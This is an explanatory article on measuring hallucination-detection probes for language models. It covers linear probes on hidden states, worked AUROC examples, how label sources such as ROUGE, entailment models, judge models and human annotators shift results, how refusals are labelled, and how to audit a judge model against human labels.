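# Evaluating hallucination probes with AUROC and labels from a judge model

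## What a hallucination probe is and how it is scored

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores how likely an answer is to be false or unsupported. Language models write wrong statements as fluently as right ones. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested a probe on answers from six 2023 models, and the share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Anyone who deploys such a model would want a warning on bad answers and would want to know how far to trust it. The usual evidence is a single number, the AUROC, which compares the probe's scores with labels that are increasingly written by another language model.

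### From hidden states to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token from the vectors of the layer below. This vector is called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. OPT-6.7b, an open model that Facebook released in 2022, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 100-token answer produces 3,200 hidden states. The model uses them only to choose the next token, but probing assumes that they also carry information about whether a statement is true or whether a source supports it.

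A linear probe takes one hidden state, h, and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total. The sigmoid maps the shifted total to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. The output p is the hallucination score.

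Developers train a probe on answers labelled 1 if hallucinated and 0 if not. They run each answer through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and store the chosen hidden state. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that minimise the total penalty, which is the sum of −log p for each hallucinated answer and −log(1 − p) for each other answer. For a hallucinated answer, the penalty is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.3 if the score is 0.1. A probe with thousands of weights can overfit its training answers, so developers penalise large weights or shorten the vector before fitting. Rathmayr and colleagues, for example, reduced hidden states of up to 5,120 numbers to 512 before fitting on 15,090 answers.

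Researchers have not agreed on which vector to use. Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle of the model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token at a layer 95% of the way through the model, then give each entity (a name, a date, a citation) the highest score among its tokens. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found that the best layer was usually between the middle and the end, and that it varied with the model and the dataset.

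The hidden states need not come from the generator, the model that wrote the answer. A company that sells access to a closed model does not share its activations, so Rathmayr and colleagues probe a separate open model, which they call the observer. They give it the finished answer with its question and source passages, and it generates no text of its own.

### What a probe saves

Probes are attractive because they need little computation. If the probe reads the generator's own hidden states, the generator has already computed them, and the probe adds one multiplication of two vectors. If it reads an observer's hidden states, it also needs one extra forward pass, which is one run of the text through the observer network. Rathmayr and colleagues measured this pass at 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, plus less than half a millisecond for the probe.

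Sampling methods take more compute because the generator has to answer the same question several times. Semantic entropy, the best known of them, draws around ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. A model that has learned the capital of France will answer Paris every time, while a guessing model's answers will vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that this takes five to ten times as much compute as answering once.

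Checking a long answer against the web takes even longer. The checker has to split the text into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and have a model compare the two. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can yield tens of claims, and each claim can take several searches and model calls. This is acceptable for an overnight audit but too slow while a user waits.

Probes for this purpose go back to 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Half the sentences were true, and their method, SAPLMA, averaged 71% accuracy with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLAMA2-7b. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few examples and asking it to judge the sentences gave about 54%. SAPLMA's classifier was a small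 neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Kossen and colleagues used logistic regression on a single hidden state. Their semantic entropy probe learns to predict whether a model's sampled answers would vary widely in meaning, so its training needs no labels of true and false. On question sets absent from training, it identified wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as measuring that variation by sampling.

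### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was finished, and the system gives the model a passage that states the tower's height and location but no date. The model answers "1889", which is true but not supported by the passage.

Whether that counts as a hallucination depends on the criterion. An answer is hallucinated under factual correctness if it says something false about the world, and under faithfulness if the given text does not support it, so "1889" is a hallucination only under faithfulness. Faithfulness is the older sense. Kossen and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to work on summarisation, where it meant content unfaithful to the source document. They describe how its meaning shifted towards non-factual content once people began to question models without giving them a document. Azaria and Mitchell explicitly set the older sense aside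 because they cared about truth "without respect to a specific input".

Both senses are in current use. Obeso and colleagues train for factual correctness, while Rathmayr and colleagues train for faithfulness, which suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where passages relevant to a question are fetched and placed in the prompt. An evaluator has to pick one sense before labelling anything, because the Eiffel Tower answer is a positive (labelled hallucinated) under one and a negative under the other. The evaluator then has to write criteria detailed enough to settle borderline cases.

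### Who writes the labels

Azaria and Mitchell had three people check 245 short model-written sentences on the web and took the majority verdict. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers, many of them several paragraphs long and full of names and dates, which is too much for a small research group to check by hand.

Because manual verification takes so long, the researchers used a judge, a language model prompted to label answers as hallucinated or not. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, picked out the entities in each answer, searched for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A human annotator re-labelled 50 of the entities, and the researchers explain that this sample was small because of the time manual verification takes.

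Other judges have an easier task. Kossen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare sentence-length answers with the known correct ones. A judge of faithfulness needs only the passages and the answer. When answers are only a word or two long, string matching can be enough, as it was for Mrykhin and Malykh on trivia questions.

Some material already has many human labels. The 15,090 answers behind the Rathmayr probe come from RAGTruth, a public benchmark that people annotated span by span. But six models from 2023 wrote those answers, so a team that wants to test a probe on this year's generator, with its own documents, starts with no labels. A judge model can quickly produce thousands of them.

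A probe is useful even though the judge can already tell good answers from bad, because the probe runs on every answer the system gives. The judge labels a fixed collection of answers once, for training and testing the probe, with as much searching as the budget allows. The judge makes mistakes, and when the probe correctly disagrees with a wrong label, its score drops.

### The AUROC, by counting pairs

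For example, suppose a probe scores three answers labelled hallucinated at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four labelled supported at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing every hallucinated answer with every supported one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the hallucinated answer has the higher score. The score of 0.9 is higher than all four supported scores, while 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than every supported score except 0.8. That makes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

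In general,

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives).

Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random supported one, with ties counting one half. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of hallucinated answers caught against the share of supported answers wrongly flagged, as the cut-off for flagging falls. The area under it equals the probability above. In the example, each of the four supported answers adds a strip one quarter wide to the area. The strip's height is the share of hallucinated answers that score higher than that supported answer, which is one third for the answer at 0.8 and 1 for each of the other three. The total area is (⅓ + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.83.

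An AUROC of 1.0 means that every hallucinated answer scores higher than every supported one, even if the scores are all low, such as 0.03 and 0.02. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A probe that gives every answer the same score also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie. An AUROC below 0.5 means that supported answers tend to score higher than hallucinated ones. Rathmayr and colleagues got 0.418 when they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to say whether an answer contained unsupported content and ranked the answers by the probability of "Yes". A linear probe on the same model's hidden states got 0.888. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, since they used a single untuned prompt, and they treat its result as a lower bound.

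AUROC does not depend on the ratio of supported to hallucinated answers. If each of the four supported answers appeared ten times, the count would be 100 pairs out of 120, still 0.83, although hallucinated answers would now be 3 in 43 instead of 3 in 7. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot use it alone to predict how many flagged answers will turn out to be supported.

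Published AUROC values for linear probes vary widely. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured 0.87 for a linear probe and 0.71 for semantic entropy. On short trivia answers by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe reached 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 from a plain measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token. Mrykhin and Malykh got between 0.51 and 0.82 from linear probes across nine combinations of model and dataset. When they trained on two datasets and tested on a third, the linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

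A more complex classifier on the same hidden states improves the score only slightly. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 pairings of model and dataset, and their scores never differed by more than 0.01. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, used all the layers at once and scored between 0.001 and 0.025 higher than a linear probe on the last layer, averaged over three tasks. Changing the hidden states has produced larger gains. Mrykhin and Malykh raised scores by up to 0.11 by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input, and Obeso and colleagues went from 0.87 to 0.90 by training small adapters inside the model. Both methods take more compute to train, and adapters can alter what the model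 writes, so a linear probe is still the sensible starting point.

All of these figures depend on whether the labels come from the judge model or from humans, so the same probe can have two different AUROCs on the same answers. An AUROC computed from the judge's labels is a judged AUROC, and one computed from human labels is a human AUROC.

### Two senses of "calibrating" a probe

"Calibrating" a probe can mean checking its scores against labels, as AUROC does, or adjusting the scores until they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of answers scored 0.3 are hallucinated. A score with this second property is called a calibrated probability, and statisticians use "calibrating" only in this sense.

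A probe can have a high AUROC even if its scores don't match how often answers are hallucinated, because the AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Squaring the seven scores from the example gives 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16 for the hallucinated answers and 0.64, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 for the supported ones. Squaring keeps positive numbers in order, so the same 10 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is still 0.83. If the scores are read as probabilities, their sum is the expected number of hallucinated answers. The original scores add up to 3.4, which is close to the actual three, but the squares add up to 2.24. A rule that flags every answer scoring above 0.5 would also now miss the hallucinated answer whose score fell from 0.7 to 0.49.

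Azaria and Mitchell had this problem with real data. On the 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, their classifier at the 28th layer reached an AUROC of 0.76 but labelled only 64% of them correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. Its scores, where higher meant more likely to be true, were too high, so it labelled about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71% without any change to the classifier.

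A cut-off of 0.5 worked better for Rathmayr and colleagues. It did nearly as well as the best possible cut-off on their whole test set, where 34.9% of the answers were hallucinated. Their expected calibration error, which measures the gap between the probe's scores and the actual frequency of hallucination, was between 0.07 and 0.09. The same cut-off worked badly for the two generators that hallucinated in only about 10% of answers, although the probe still ranked those answers with an AUROC above 0.8.

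## Deciding what the labels mean and where they come from

To compute an AUROC, an evaluator needs a label for every answer in the test set. Researchers get labels by counting the words an answer shares with a known correct one, by running an entailment model that tests whether the correct answer implies the generated one, by prompting a judge model, or by asking people. Human labels cost the most, and researchers use them to check the others. Changing only the label source can change a detector's AUROC by more than 0.25, partly because labellers can apply different criteria for "hallucinated".

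### Counting shared words

Many question sets come with a reference answer, usually a name, a date or a short phrase. ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for scoring summaries, compares an answer with the reference by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form,

ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

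The researcher picks a threshold and labels every answer that scores below it hallucinated.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of answers that are mislabelled when they are scored by word overlap with a reference, using the common threshold of 0.3. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave the right year in a twelve-word sentence. The reference was "1813", so the score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, and the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, no answer of six words or more can reach 0.3. Asked how many episodes one season of a television series had, a model wrote "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". The two share one word out of two, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer is labelled correct.

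The threshold also varies between papers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules used in four detector papers from 2024, which include ROUGE-L cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 and sentence-embedding similarity cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9. AUROCs from these papers are therefore hard to compare with each other, even on the same questions.

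### The same detectors under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the label source matters. They generated answers to three question sets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and labelled every answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the generated answer.

To see which was closer to human opinion, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The judge had a precision of 0.736, meaning that people agreed with 73.6% of its hallucination labels, and a recall of 0.957, meaning that it caught 95.7% of the answers people called hallucinated. ROUGE had the same recall, 0.957, but a precision of only 0.401. These proportions fit 70 answers that people called hallucinated, of which each method caught 67. The judge flagged 91 answers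 to do so and ROUGE flagged 167. (In discussing this result the researchers describe ROUGE as precise but prone to miss hallucinations, which is the reverse of what their table and abstract report.)

Janiak and colleagues picked the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, because they wanted to study ROUGE's failures. When two labellers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so this sample contains more labelling errors than a random one would. It supports ranking the judge above ROUGE, but the judge's precision of 0.736 on this sample is not an estimate of its precision in general.

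They then computed AUROCs for six detectors under both sets of labels. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy measure how much repeated answers to the same question vary. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how widely the hidden states spread. The table shows the largest shifts, which came from Mistral on NQ-Open, and the smaller shifts from Llama on TriviaQA.

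| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE labels | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge labels | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE labels | Llama, TriviaQA: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
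| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.604 | 0.509 |

The headline result is a 45.9% fall in AUROC for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the drop of 0.268 divided by the lower score. Readers would expect the drop to be divided by the ROUGE figure of 0.852, which gives 31.5%. The fall is still large and leaves perplexity not far above chance.

Switching from ROUGE labels to judge labels also changes the order of the detectors. For Mistral on NQ-Open, eRank is first under ROUGE labels, while semantic entropy moves from fourth to first under judge labels. ROUGE does not inflate every AUROC, because on Llama's trivia answers the three detectors based on probabilities and sampling scored higher under judge labels.

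ROUGE marked only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. At least a third of the answers ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were therefore correct according to the judge. Most of ROUGE's errors were correct answers that ran too long, so a detector whose score rises with length does well on ROUGE labels without detecting false answers. The problem shrinks when answers are as short as the references. With five short example answers in Llama's prompt, the average AUROC of perplexity was 0.783 under ROUGE and 0.784 under the judge. For Mistral, the two still differed, at 0.806 and 0.645. Janiak and colleagues also compared BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval with the judge's labels on answers generated without examples in the prompt, and all four separated correct from incorrect answers less well than ROUGE.

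The judge's labels are closer to human opinion than ROUGE's, but the AUROC of 0.584 was still measured against the judge's labels, and nobody has computed it against human labels for the same answers. All six detectors were also unsupervised, meaning they weren't trained on labels. A trained probe's AUROC might shift by more or by less. If its training labels also came from ROUGE, the probe could learn to flag long answers and then score well on test labels with the same fault.

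Changing the labels can also raise an AUROC. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) studied whether models recognise when the retrieved passages cannot answer a question. Two models had AUROCs near chance when the labels came from the benchmark's list of relevant passages, but 0.72 and 0.68 when a judge read the passages to assign the labels.

### Unsupported or false

Faithfulness and factual correctness, which gave opposite labels to the Eiffel Tower answer, also come apart when a labeller compares an answer with a short reference. Valjakka and colleagues write the two criteria as formulas. Let a be the answer, R the reference, and claims(a) the separate claims the answer makes. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. Then

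y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise;

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊨ ¬c, or is verifiable and not true, and 0 otherwise.

A label of 1 means the answer is hallucinated. "Verifiable" covers specific details such as names, dates, numbers and places, so a vague remark cannot meet the second condition.

| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
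| Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |

The criteria disagree only on the second answer, which is correct at its core but adds a true detail that the reference omits. This case is common because chat models often elaborate and references are short. Both criteria count the invented founding date against the third answer, even though its core is correct, because both formulas apply to the whole answer.

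Under y_fact, any answer that contradicts the reference is labeled 1, which relies on the reference being right. If an answer key is out of date, an answer that gives the current fact is wrongly labeled 1, a false positive.

Neither criterion is better in general. The trouble starts when a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness and its labels follow y_faith.

### Testing label sources against people

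Valjakka and colleagues tested how often that happens. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that need two facts combined) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer under y_fact, starting from the reference and searching the web when the reference did not settle a claim. The annotator labelled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as not hallucinated.

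A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept their own share of positives. Here it was about 50%, and kappa was 0.808, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Janiak and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.723 between the judge and people and 0.142 between ROUGE and people, which match this formula. Their annotators reached 0.799 among themselves.

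Entailment models did worst. An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Unlike ROUGE, it doesn't need the texts to share words. Valjakka and colleagues gave a large one, T5-11B, the reference as the first text and the model's answer as the second, and labelled the answer hallucinated if the probability was below 0.5. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted, and kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05 for the three generators. The reference "Paris" does not imply that Paris lies on the Seine, so even a perfect entailment model will reject an answer that adds this detail. Tuning the threshold on the human labels themselves lowered it to 0.01, but kappa stayed below 0.4.

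ROUGE's errors in this study were mostly the opposite of those in the earlier audit. With thresholds chosen by cross-validation, it missed 195 of the 401 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 63 of the other 499. This is probably because the threshold was 0.07 or lower instead of 0.3. At 0.07, a 20-word answer counts as correct if it shares a single word, such as "the", with an eight-word reference. A higher threshold catches more wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones that elaborate on the reference. Valjakka and colleagues found no setting that brought kappa above 0.5.

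### Naming the criterion in the judge's prompt

The researchers then had seven judge models label all 900 answers using different prompts. In the faithfulness prompt, they defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and ruled out outside knowledge. In the factual-correctness prompt, they said that a detail missing from the reference is not a hallucination unless it is false. The table shows agreement with the annotator on the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, of which 134 were hallucinated and 166 were not. False positives are correct answers that the judge flagged, and false negatives are hallucinated answers that it did not flag.

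| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: kappa | False positives / negatives | Factual-correctness prompt: kappa | False positives / negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 110 / 1 | 0.779 | 20 / 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 70 / 3 | 0.756 | 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 58 / 13 | 0.655 | 23 / 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 27 / 16 | 0.764 | 17 / 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 52 / 14 | 0.591 | 23 / 37 |
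| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 96 / 12 | 0.483 | 42 / 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 59 / 36 | 0.303 | 13 / 85 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged two thirds of the correct answers. It flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed. An AUROC computed from those labels would compare every positive with the same three negatives, so we would learn almost nothing about the detector from it.

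Claude Opus 4.7's labels barely changed when it was told to look for false claims. They were already close to the human labels, and Valjakka and colleagues did not identify why it differs from GPT-5.4. The results don't show that GPT-5.4 is the worse judge, because it applied the definition in the prompt almost literally and the study has no human faithfulness labels to check it against. The annotators labelled only factual correctness. For an evaluator who wants to measure faithfulness, Claude's tolerance of unsupported but true details could be the bigger problem.

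The factual-correctness prompt had more rules and a decision tree, so the researchers tested whether the added detail explained the gain. They wrote a long faithfulness prompt and a short factual-correctness prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Over the 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts had a kappa of 0.409 (short) and 0.305 (long), and the factual-correctness prompts had 0.714 (short) and 0.739 (long). The longer wording was therefore not what helped, and most of the gain can come from one line in the short factual-correctness prompt: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

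An experiment gives more direct evidence that elaboration causes the false positives. The researchers took answers that a judge had labelled under the faithfulness prompt, cut out the elaborations and had the answers labelled again. The false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so elaboration explains much of the error but not all of it. Forty-five wrongly flagged answers became correct negatives, and four changed in the other direction.

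The better prompt also has limits. With it, Llama-3-8B flagged too few hallucinations instead of too many, and it missed 117 of the 153 in Mistral's answers. All seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, had correctly labelled six simple cases, one for each branch of the decision tree. A judge that labels simple cases correctly can still fail on real answers, so the evaluator has to compare its labels with human labels on a sample of real answers.

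With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached kappas of 0.76 to 0.78 on answers by Llama and Gemma, which is not clearly below the human figure of 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). On Mistral's answers they reached only 0.62 to 0.71. Human labels are also imperfect, since the two annotators disagreed on 14 of 99 TruthfulQA answers. The study treats one annotator's labels as the truth throughout.

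### What to do with refusals

A model may reply that it doesn't know or that it lacks the information to answer. Such a reply contains nothing false but doesn't answer the question, and researchers label it in incompatible ways.

Papers differ in how they label refusals. Janiak and colleagues had their judge return "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and counted refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training a detector on some models and using it on others, groups explicit refusals with correct answers. Valjakka and colleagues also label "I am not sure" as not hallucinated, unless the reply contains a specific false detail. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, gives refusals their own label and leaves them out of the AUROC.

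The effect can be large. In the previous section's example, the three hallucinated answers scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the four supported answers scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the AUROC was 10/12, or about 0.83. We can add three refusals to which the probe gives low scores of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. If they count as supported, 19 of the 3 × 7 = 21 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC rises to 0.90. If they count as hallucinated, 13 of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC drops to 0.54. The last column shows the results when the refusals get high scores instead.

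| Treatment of the refusals | Prevalence | AUROC, refusals at 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | AUROC, refusals at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Counted as supported | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Counted as hallucinated | 6 of 10 (60%) | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The probe ranks the seven real answers equally well in every row, but its AUROC ranges from near chance to 0.90 depending on the labelling rule, which many readers would not look up.

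Refusals can be common enough for this to matter. With example answers in its prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions in the study by Janiak and colleagues, while Mistral refused 230. Under their rule, which counts refusals as hallucinations, about 82% of Llama's answers were hallucinated. Counting refusals as correct would have lowered that share to about 59%, and excluding them would have lowered it to about 76%. Because the two models refused at different rates, the rule also distorts comparisons between generators.

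Counting refusals as hallucinations is hard to justify for a probe that warns users, because a user who reads "I don't know" needs no warning. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases, so a probe could raise its AUROC by recognising those phrases without getting better at detecting false claims. Counting refusals as correct creates the same problem, because the same phrases make them easy to identify as negatives. The safest course is to label refusals separately, leave them out of the AUROC, and report how many there were. The count would show whether a model avoided hallucinations by refusing to answer.

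Judges seem to recognise refusals reliably, so a separate refusal label is easy to add. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini judge sorted answers into refusals and hallucinations, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 randomly sampled answers. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) used a judge with a refusal label on coding requests, and on 138 responses the judge identified every refusal that people had identified. The overall kappa was 0.91, but the researchers had rechecked each disagreement with the judge before finalising the human labels, which tends to raise agreement.

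### What the judge's prompt has to state

The judge prompt that Janiak and colleagues printed does not define a correct answer. It starts with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible, apparently carried over from the generator's prompt, followed by four labelled examples. In one, an answer that adds true detail is marked correct. In another, a wrong name is marked incorrect. The other two are refusals. The prompt doesn't specify how to label other cases, such as an answer with the right name and a wrong date. An evaluator can avoid this by writing down the criterion for correctness, the unit to be labelled, the evidence to use and how to treat refusals.

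The judge prompt should define "hallucination" or "factual", because judges interpret these words differently. For factual correctness, it should include the rule that a true detail doesn't count as a hallucination just because the reference omits it. For faithfulness, it should include the rule that a claim the source doesn't support counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

The unit that gets one label can be a whole answer, a sentence, a claim or an entity. Li and colleagues label whole answers because smaller units are hard to define in the same way for trivia, code and mathematics. With whole-answer labels, longer answers are more likely to count as hallucinated. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being false, 5% of one-claim answers and about 40% of ten-claim answers would be hallucinated. Long answers are also harder to label. The three strongest judges in the study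 by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Smaller units partly avoid these problems but need a probe that scores the same units, as the entity-level probe by Obeso and colleagues does.

Evidence is whatever the judge may use to check a claim: the reference, a set of passages, search results or its own memory. Valjakka and colleagues used a factual-correctness prompt that supplied only the reference, so the judge had to rely on memory to check added details, while the annotators could search the web. The prompt also has to specify how to label claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Obeso and colleagues counted them as hallucinated. This makes a factual-correctness label partly a measure of faithfulness to the web, and some true but obscure facts will be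 counted as false.

For short trivia answers and a judge with search results, a prompt that settles all of this could read:

> Give the whole answer one label. Choose "hallucinated" if any specific claim in the answer contradicts the reference answer or if the search results show that claim to be false. Do not choose "hallucinated" merely because the reference omits a detail. Choose "refusal" if the answer declines to respond and makes no specific claim. Choose "unverifiable" if you find no false claim but the search results leave at least one claim unsettled. Otherwise choose "correct".

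## Checking the judge against human labels

To check a judge, an evaluator has people label a sample of the answers the judge has labelled, then counts how often the judge disagrees with them and in which direction. Published checks are often small, and some use a different task from the one the probe's labels came from.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The evaluator keeps the judge's model version, prompt and search tools fixed and runs the judge on every answer in the test set. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt after seeing the human labels has used the audit sample for tuning and needs a new sample to check the judge.

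A simple random sample is inefficient when the judge flags few answers. If it flags 5%, a sample of 200 will include only about 10 flagged answers. Sampling at random within each verdict, say 100 flagged answers and 100 unflagged ones, gives a much better estimate of how often the flags are wrong. Flagged answers then make up half the sample instead of 5%, so the evaluator has to reweight the counts before computing rates for the whole test set.

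The annotators see the question, the answer, the evidence and the written criterion, but not the judge's verdict or the probe's score. An annotator who knows that the judge rejected a date may keep searching until something seems to contradict it. At least two people label each answer independently, because their agreement with each other is a realistic target for the judge's agreement with them. If they disagree, another person decides, also without seeing the verdict.

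Human labelers should not see the judge's verdicts until their labels are final. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the researchers rechecked only the labels, out of 138, that the judge disagreed with, so they would have missed any mistake that the human and the judge both made. Also rechecking an equal number of randomly chosen labels that the judge agreed with would have been fairer.

The evaluator then publishes the number of answers for each combination of human label and judge verdict, with separate counts for each generator and each task.

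### Sensitivity, false-positive rate and kappa

With two possible labels, these counts form a confusion matrix of four cells. True positives (TP) are answers that both people and the judge call hallucinated, and true negatives (TN) are answers that both accept. False negatives (FN) are hallucinated answers that the judge passed, and false positives (FP) are correct answers that it flagged. Then

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN);

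false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN);

agreement = (TP + TN) / all answers.

Raw agreement is the figure papers quote most readily, but it misleads when hallucinations are rare. Suppose people call 50 of 1,000 answers hallucinated. A judge that never flags anything agrees with them on 950 answers, or 95%. The table compares this judge with a useful one, first on the same 1,000 answers and then on a set where half the answers are hallucinated. Sensitivity is another name for recall.

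| | Never flags, 5% hallucinated | Useful judge, 5% hallucinated | Useful judge, 50% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| Correct answers flagged | 0 of 950 | 38 of 950 | 20 of 500 |
| Agreement | 95.0% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Agreement is nearly the same for the useless judge and the useful one. Kappa distinguishes them because it corrects for chance agreement, which is 88% for the useful judge when positives are rare. But kappa also depends on prevalence. It rises from 0.60 to 0.76 between the last two columns although the judge behaves identically, so a kappa from a balanced benchmark is a poor estimate of the kappa on a generator that seldom hallucinates. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, and an evaluator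 also needs them to work out how the judge's errors shift the AUROC.

Even if the judge has a low false-positive rate, many of the answers it flags can be correct. In the middle column, nearly half of the test-set answers it labels "hallucinated" (38 of 78) are correct.

Every one of these rates comes with sampling error. For a rate p measured on n randomly drawn answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs between

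(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If the judge flags 80 of 100 answers that people labeled hallucinated, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 71% to 87%. If it flags 320 of 400, the interval is 76% to 84%. Only answers that people labeled hallucinated count toward these totals, so a sample of several hundred answers can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity.

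### An audit of entity labels

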